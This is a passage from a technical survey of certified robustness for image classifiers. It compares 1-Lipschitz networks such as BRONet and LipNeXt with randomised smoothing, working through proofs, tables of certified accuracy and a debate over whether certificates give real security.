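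Enlarging the images to 256 × 256 pixels raised the UGNN's accuracy on raw pixels to 78.5 per cent. Brau and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy in this setting, and the UGNN's was higher than that of the other three networks at every radius up to 0.5.

This comparison favours the UGNN, because the radii refer to the enlarged image. If the enlargement repeats each original pixel in an 8 × 8 block, a perturbation of the original image becomes 8 times as long, so a certificate of 0.5 for the enlarged image guarantees only about 0.06 for the original. The other networks shrink the image back to 32 × 32 by keeping single pixels, so their certificates apply unchanged to the original. Enlargement also moves images of different classes further apart, which makes them easier for a 1-Lipschitz score to separate and may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

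### Learning a signed distance through the loss

Training can also push a 1-Lipschitz score towards a unit gradient. For an example with label y = 1 or −1, the hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss is

−y·F(x) + λ·max(0, m − y·F(x)).

The first term rewards high scores for positive examples and low scores for negative ones. A 1-Lipschitz score separates the two groups most when it changes as steeply as the constraint allows. The second term penalises any example whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least m, and λ weights this penalty.

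Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use this loss to detect anomalies. They have only normal examples and generate the negative ones themselves. They start from random points, move each one part of the way towards the current boundary along the gradient, train the network on the result, and repeat.

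The theorem assumes that the negative examples fill the rest of a bounded region, apart from a gap of width 2m around the normal data. The 1-Lipschitz function with the smallest average loss then equals, up to the constant m, the signed distance to the edge of the normal data. This result holds under ideal sampling, and a trained network only approximates that function.

The theorem is stated for every λ > 0, but when λ is small, the signed distance may not minimise the loss. Suppose normal data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and negative examples evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 10, with a negligible gap. If the score is the signed distance, the two groups' average scores differ by 4.35. The function c − |x − 0.1| gives a difference of 4.51 for any constant c, so it has a lower loss when λ is small. Béthune and colleagues showed in 2021 that without the second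 term of the loss, the best function can have an error rate close to 50 per cent even when the classes do not overlap. A large λ therefore matters for interpreting the score as a distance, although the certificates are sound for any λ.

They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a random normal example scores higher than a random anomaly. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The 1-Lipschitz property also gives a certified AUROC, which is a lower bound on the AUROC after any attack up to a given radius. Each value below is an average over ten tasks, each treating one class as normal.

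| Dataset | No attack | Radius 16/255 | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5% | 89.9% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 22.5% |

Without attacks, the method did about as well on MNIST as Deep SVDD (94.8 per cent), a neural anomaly detector without certificates. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly better than guessing, while Deep SVDD reached 64.8 per cent. When Béthune and colleagues trained the method on photographs of cats and used dogs as anomalies, the AUROC was barely above 55 per cent. They note that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of similarity for complex images. For such images, even an accurate distance to the edge of the data therefore does little to help recognise anomalies.

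Computer graphics also needs distance estimates that never exceed the true distance, because a renderer uses them to step along a ray without passing through a shape's surface. Graphics researchers often train networks with a penalty on gradients whose length differs from 1. Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, observed that the gradient's length can still exceed 1 after long training with this penalty, so the network can overestimate the distance. They therefore used layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction and trained them with the hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss.

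### Current 1-Lipschitz networks

The largest recent 1-Lipschitz networks are designed to make margins as large as possible, not to output exact distances. Their robustness certificate is the ordinary Lipschitz-margin one, which divides the margin by √2.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced BRONet. Its layers use matrices of the form

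W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a freely trainable matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves length. For V = (1, 0)ᵀ, it changes the sign of the first coordinate. Some earlier orthogonal layers relied on iterative approximations, which can leave the layer not quite 1-Lipschitz.

Lai and colleagues also prove that a small Lipschitz constant limits how well a network can achieve large margins on all training images at once. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, leaving more of the network's capacity for the others.

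*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes convolutions. A small convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The optimiser updates these matrices by small rotations, which keep them orthogonal up to small errors, and a correction after each epoch removes the accumulated error. This takes little enough computation to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

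The table gives accuracy and certified accuracy as percentages. The radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. "Generated" means the training set also included images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Network | Generated | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
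| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies up to 81.7 per cent of the test images at a radius of 36/255, which is just beyond the tube estimated for the ordinary ResNet32 in the line-search experiments.

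The loss of accuracy depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, BRONet trained without generated images is about 10 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet32, which reached 91.2 per cent. LipNeXt trained with generated images is slightly more accurate than the ResNet32, although better undefended networks exist. The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76 per cent of images correctly and the largest LipNeXt 57 per cent.

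Larger certificates reduce accuracy more. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It certifies 22.4 per cent of images at that radius, compared with 14.2 per cent for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison, but its accuracy is only 41 per cent. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the older AOL design certifies 49 per cent at 108/255, more than either BRONet or LipNeXt, but its accuracy is 71.6 per cent.

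More parameters help if there are enough training images. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops in certified accuracy to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images reverses them. But the benefit of extra data grows slowly. According to the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, one study of CIFAR-10 found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

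von Berg and colleagues give a theoretical reason for expecting robust networks to be large. For noisy data that meet a certain statistical condition, they prove that fitting n training examples closely while keeping a large average distance to the boundary takes on the order of n·D parameters, where D is the number of input dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, n·D is about 154 million. The theorem leaves the constant factor open, and the relevant dimension may be smaller if the images lie near a lower-dimensional surface.

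All these networks need special layers and training from scratch, so the approach cannot certify an existing model. The tutorial describes several Lipschitz replacements for self-attention but reports no known transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

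## Comparison with randomised smoothing

Unlike the 1-Lipschitz designs, randomised smoothing works with any classifier, even one the user can only query, but it certifies a new classifier built from the original. Its certificate is also a lower bound on the distance to a decision boundary, so we can compare it directly with the line search.

Start with a base classifier and a noise level s. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each number in the input x, and let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns the noisy copy to class c. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Write p_A for that probability and p_B for the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

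R = (s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the smoothed prediction. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

With s = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 0.37. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes s·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.32 for the same s and p_A.

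### Why the radius is valid

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. For a given class, let h(z) be 1 where the base classifier predicts that class and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed probability of the class is p(x) = E[h(x + sZ)], where Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables and E is the average over Z.

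1. The function h jumps at the boundary, but the Gaussian density is smooth, so we can differentiate the density instead. For any direction u of length 1, this gives u·∇p(x) = E[h(x + sZ)·(Z·u)]/s.
2. Among all functions h with values between 0 and 1 and the same average p, the one that makes this slope largest equals 1 where Z·u is largest and 0 elsewhere. It is 1 exactly where Z·u ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p), and the slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/s, where φ is the normal density. Any other h has a smaller slope, because moving some of its weight towards larger values of Z·u would increase the average.
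3. By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is ∇p(x)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))). Its length is therefore at most 1/s.

So Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/s-Lipschitz. A perturbation δ lowers the top class's value by at most ‖δ‖/s and raises any other class's value by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/s and stays positive while ‖δ‖ < R.

With two classes, s·Φ⁻¹(p_A) is a 1-Lipschitz score whose zero set is the smoothed classifier's decision boundary. The certified radius is the Lipschitz-margin certificate for this score, so it is sound at every input, however far it is from the boundary.

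Passing the probability through Φ⁻¹ lets the certificate grow without limit as p_A approaches 1. Salman and colleagues also prove that p itself has Lipschitz constant at most 0.80/s, but a certificate based on that constant never exceeds 0.63s, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

For a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no predictions and the certified radius is exact. In the earlier example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (4, 2), the distance to the boundary is 3. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the prediction, and it has standard deviation s, so p_A = Φ(3/s). The radius s·Φ⁻¹(p_A) is therefore 3 for every noise level.

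A flat boundary is also the worst case. Cohen and colleagues prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any perturbation longer than the certified radius, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed version changes its prediction. With two classes, that base classifier is linear. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the base classifier. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) does this by assuming, for example, that the base classifier is a decision tree.

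### How many votes a radius takes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates it by sampling. It first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and computes a lower confidence limit for p_A, which is below the true value with probability at least 99.9 per cent. It uses 1 minus this limit for p_B, and abstains if the limit is not above one half.

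The table shows the radii that follow for s = 0.25.

| Votes for the winning class, out of 100,000 | Lower limit for p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

If all n votes agree, the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, Φ⁻¹ of this limit is about 3.8, so the radius can be at most 3.8s, or 0.95 for s = 0.25. This holds even if the base classifier predicts the same class everywhere and the true distance is infinite. The maximum radius grows slowly with n, from 0.68 for 2,000 votes to 1.09 for a million.

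Both methods have a maximum radius they can certify. For the line search, this maximum is the tube radius σ(ρ), which depends on the curvature of the decision boundary and on how well we can bound that curvature. For smoothing, it depends on the noise level and the number of votes, both of which the user chooses.

However, raising the noise level reduces accuracy. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier was 67 per cent accurate at s = 0.25, 57 per cent at s = 0.5 and 44 per cent at s = 1. At s = 1, it certified 12 per cent of images at a radius of 3, far above the largest radius that could be certified at s = 0.25.

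The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise with s = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14, nearly 15 times the largest certificate. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images and may classify them badly, so Cohen and colleagues train the base network on them.

### The smoothed boundary

The smoothed classifier has its own decision boundary, and its certificates do not apply to the base classifier. Suppose a base classifier on the number line predicts class A within 0.1 of zero and class B elsewhere. At zero, noise with s = 0.25 stays within 0.1 only 31 per cent of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts B, with a certified radius of 0.12. The base classifier predicts A at zero, and its prediction changes at a distance of 0.1.

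The certificate for B is also loose, though sound. The smoothed classifier predicts B everywhere, but we cannot infer that from the two probabilities at zero.

Brau and colleagues (2023) object that randomised smoothing proves robustness for the smoothed classifier and not for the original. This is a problem for someone auditing an existing network, who needs certificates for that network, but not for someone building a system, who can deploy the smoothed classifier and rely on its certificates.

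### Assumptions, guarantees and costs

The table compares smoothing with the capped certificate min(t(x)/ρ, σ(ρ)).

| | Line search | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier | the original network | the vote over noisy copies |
| Assumptions on the network | smooth scores with non-zero gradient near the boundary | none |
| Where the bound holds | everywhere, but the cap replaces t/ρ outside the tube | everywhere |
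| Guarantee | certain if σ(ρ) is proven, on average if estimated | for each input, with a chosen confidence |
| Cost with 10 classes | 9 gradients and about 150 passes | thousands to 100,000 passes |
| Largest radius | σ(ρ) | 3.8s with 100,000 votes |
| Effect on accuracy | none | falls as the noise grows |

The line-search theorem excludes ReLU networks, while the smoothing certificate of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier. Smoothing also extends to inputs that are not lists of numbers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* certifies safety filters that judge an image and a text together. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly changes the text. Certifying the two parts separately is not enough, because changes that are safe in each part alone can together flip the decision. The line search has no direct counterpart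 for text, since words have no gradient direction to follow.

An estimated tube radius σ̂ fails for a small share of inputs on average, and an attacker can search for those inputs. In randomised smoothing, the only randomness is the noise that the certifier draws, so the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1 per cent for any input an attacker submits, provided the noise is new each time. Across 10,000 certified images, we should expect at most 10 false certificates.

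The certificate concerns the exact probabilities, but in use the smoothed classifier must estimate its prediction from a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues make it abstain if the vote is too close. An attacker can move an input almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote may be nearly tied. The exact prediction stays the same there, but the classifier often abstains. On unperturbed ImageNet images, the classifier abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 votes and 1 per cent with 10,000.

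The line search is usually faster than smoothing. It takes one gradient and about 17 forward passes per rival class, and the original network still needs only one forward pass to make a prediction. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image by smoothing and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image.

The difference in compute shrinks as the number of classes grows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the Closest Boundary strategy would need 999 gradients and, at 17 passes per rival, about 17,000 forward passes. The compute needed for smoothing does not depend on the number of classes, so smoothing with 2,000 votes would certify faster. Fast Outer Boundary would still need only one search, but the distance theorem does not cover it in general.

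### Certified accuracy

Zargarbashi and colleagues recently reported a certified accuracy of 56.1 per cent for randomised smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, using a noise level of 0.5 and 2,000 forward passes per image. The largest LipNeXt reaches 41.2 per cent at almost the same radius, with a single pass and no statistical error.

For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues reported these percentages in 2019, using the best network for each radius:

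| Method | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues | 73 | 58 | 38 |
| The same with pre-training and extra unlabelled images | 81 | 63 | 37 |

These results are seven years old, so they are a lower bound on what smoothing can achieve today. Even so, the 63 per cent certified at a radius of 0.5 is higher than the 55.8 per cent that LipNeXt certifies at the smaller radius of 0.42.

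Salman and colleagues obtained their gains by adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples made to fool it. They attacked the smoothed classifier, which gave noticeably higher certified accuracies than attacking the base network directly. For each training image, they looked for a perturbation that lowered the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies, then trained the base network on noisy versions of the perturbed image. The certificates still come from the vote, because adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness.

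Brau and colleagues compared the line search with CLEVER, which estimates a local Lipschitz certificate by sampling, but not with smoothing. We cannot compare the published numbers directly because they are not all on the same scale. The smoothing radii refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, where a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by 255 grey levels or 100 of them by about 25 each. Brau and colleagues normalised at least some of their inputs, which changes the length of every perturbation.

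Brau and colleagues used ordinary networks, while smoothing usually trains a base network on noisy images and certifies its majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They also reported average bounds and failure rates for images near the boundary, whereas certified accuracy is a fraction of all test images. A fair comparison would need a proven tube radius, a single pixel scale, the whole test set and networks trained suitably for each method.

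Image resolution also matters, because enlarging an image lengthens every perturbation. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images also stay recognisable under more noise, so smoothing can use a larger s and certify larger radii on them.

The capped certificate for the CIFAR-10 network cannot reach a radius of 0.25, whatever the pixel scale, because the network's estimated tube radius was at most 0.17 for any ρ up to 2. Converting that estimate from normalised inputs would only make it smaller. Randomised smoothing certified up to 81 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.25, though with different networks.

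Comparisons between other families of certificates are also rare. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the yearly verification competition VNN-COMP covers neither smoothing nor Lipschitz methods. They ask researchers to report memory use and the potential for parallel computation along with running time. Smoothing can spread its votes over many processors, so its delay may be much shorter than if it ran the passes one after another.

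### The curvature of a smoothed score

Smoothing could supply a known bound M on the Hessian, which the line search lacks. For two classes, the score is f(x) = p(x) − ½, where p is the smoothed probability of one of them. This score is infinitely differentiable even if the base network has corners, because differentiating it only requires differentiating the Gaussian density. For the V-shaped boundary y = |x|, smoothing with s = 0.25 rounds off the corner, and the new boundary crosses the vertical axis at about y = 0.19.

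Singla and Feizi prove that the Hessian of p has norm at most 1/s². A short calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a smaller constant. The second derivative of p in a direction u is

E[h(x + sZ)·((Z·u)² − 1)] / s².

This is largest when h equals 1 where |Z·u| > 1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 2φ(1)/s² ≈ 0.484/s². Swapping these two values of h gives the same magnitude with a negative sign. So M = 0.484/s² is valid for every base network, and for s = 0.25 it is about 7.7.

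With M known, we can apply the curvature certificate of Entesari and colleagues to the smoothed score. Suppose the base classifier predicts A in a flat slab that extends 0.259 to each side of x, and B outside. With s = 0.25, p is 0.7 at x and its gradient is zero by symmetry. Four distances are then of interest:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smoothing radius, s·Φ⁻¹(0.7) | 0.131 |
| Curvature certificate, √(2 × 0.2/M) | 0.227 |
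| Distance to the smoothed boundary | 0.245 |
| Distance to the base classifier's boundary | 0.259 |

The ordinary smoothing radius allows for the steepest slope possible at p = 0.7. Knowing that the gradient is zero at x rules out this slope there and increases the certified radius by more than 70 per cent.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) develops this idea by deriving the largest certificate provable from p and its gradient. In the slab example, that certificate is 0.245, the exact distance to the smoothed boundary. The paper also shows that smoothed functions cannot approximate every Lipschitz function, because their curvature is also limited.

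The gradient is hard to measure because the paper's estimator needs a number of samples proportional to the input dimension. If we estimate the gradient by averaging the noise vectors of all copies that vote for A, the error typically has length √(p·n/N)/s, for n input numbers and N votes. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 numbers, 100,000 votes and p = 0.7, the error is about 1.03/s, while the true gradient is at most 0.35/s. To avoid needing so many samples, the paper proposes Gaussian Dipole Smoothing, a modified noise scheme with a related certificate that does not require the full gradient.

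The line search gains less from smoothing. Proving a tube radius also requires a lower bound m on the gradient near the boundary, and smoothing provides only an upper bound. The gradient can even be zero on the smoothed classifier's boundary. For example, if we narrow the slab until it extends only 0.169 to each side of its centre, p peaks at exactly one half along the centre. The smoothed classifier's boundary then lies along the centre, where the gradient is zero, so no positive m exists.

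Even a good lower bound would not help much. The gradient of p is at most 0.399/s, so m/M is at most 0.82s. The largest tube radius from the earlier Taylor bound is 0.414·m/M, so it is at most 0.34s. For s = 0.25 this is 0.085, about an eleventh of the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 100,000 votes. The combination would also need more computation than smoothing alone, because the search needs thousands of votes to evaluate the score at each point along the line.

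### Certificates from neighbouring inputs

Nearby certificates are another source of information about a smoothed classifier. In 2022, Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, proposed searching for a point x₂ whose certified ball contains the ball around x. If x₂ has radius r₂, the prediction at x is stable out to

r₂ − ‖x₂ − x‖.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the reported certificate is larger for more than 80 per cent of images, with an average gain of 5 per cent.

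With exact probabilities, however, a single neighbouring ball cannot enlarge the certificate. The proof above shows that moving the input changes R by at most the distance moved, so r₂ is at most R(x) + ‖x₂ − x‖, and the new bound never exceeds R(x). Any gain from a single ball must therefore come from sampling or the limits on pixel values.

Sampling can produce a gain because the lower confidence limit varies from point to point. With the 1,000 votes used for Tiny-ImageNet, a neighbour may get a more favourable count by chance. Choosing the best of many neighbours also makes the chosen limit more likely to be too high, so the confidence level has to allow for the number of points tried.

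Pixel limits give a gain even when the probabilities are exact. The nearest point to x on the boundary of the neighbour's ball may have pixel values outside the valid range. An attacker who must submit a valid image cannot use that point and has to move further from x to leave the ball.

Several balls together can also certify a larger radius than one ball alone. In the slab example with s = 0.25, the ball around x has radius 0.131. The point on its edge directly towards one side of the slab has a certified radius of 0.087, so the ball around that point reaches 0.218 from x. In one dimension, adding one such ball on each side raises the certificate at x from 0.131 to 0.218. In an image space, the extra balls must cover every direction, and Cullen and colleagues note that the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. They therefore combine no more than two neighbouring balls.

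### Whether a certificate provides security

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a deployed model secure. Their main objection is that the certified prediction may be wrong. An attacker may already have altered the input, and an adversarial example can also be certified. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 at every input, so all its predictions are certified but carry no information about the input.

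The ImageNet result of Zargarbashi and colleagues shows that this matters even without an attacker. Smoothing certified 70.1 per cent of predictions, but certified accuracy was 56.1 per cent, so one in five certified predictions was wrong.

Cullen and colleagues also object that attackers need not keep to the chosen measure of size. A Euclidean certificate gives little protection against a small rotation of the image, which can be a large Euclidean perturbation. If all pixels change at once, the certificate covers only slight changes, and larger ones may still be hard to see. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 36/255 allows every colour value to change by 0.65 grey levels, and smoothing's cap of 0.95 allows 4.4.

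Publishing certificates can help an attacker, who learns that searching inside the certified ball is pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade users to neglect other protections.

They accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but think that the false confidence may outweigh the benefit. To the reply that certificates are still research tools for technical users who understand the limits, they answer that people without this background will also rely on the results, so researchers should explain the limits now.

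Zargarbashi and colleagues take a more favourable view of how useful certificates are in practice. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most r, and the input we receive has a certificate larger than r. The original input then lies inside the certified ball, so it has the same prediction. We can conclude this without knowing whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues agree with this reasoning when r is known, but they doubt that real attackers stay within such a limit, and they stress that the unchanged prediction may still be wrong.

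The cap on a certificate affects how easily an altered input can look safe if an attacker can exceed r. An input that lies ρ·σ(ρ) beyond the decision boundary receives the largest line-search certificate available. For the CIFAR-10 network of Brau and colleagues, with the estimated tube radius as the cap, this distance is only 0.19. Beyond it, the certificate no longer distinguishes an altered image from one that lies far inside its class. With smoothing at s = 0.25, an attacker must move the input at least 0.95 beyond the smoothed boundary to obtain the largest certificate.
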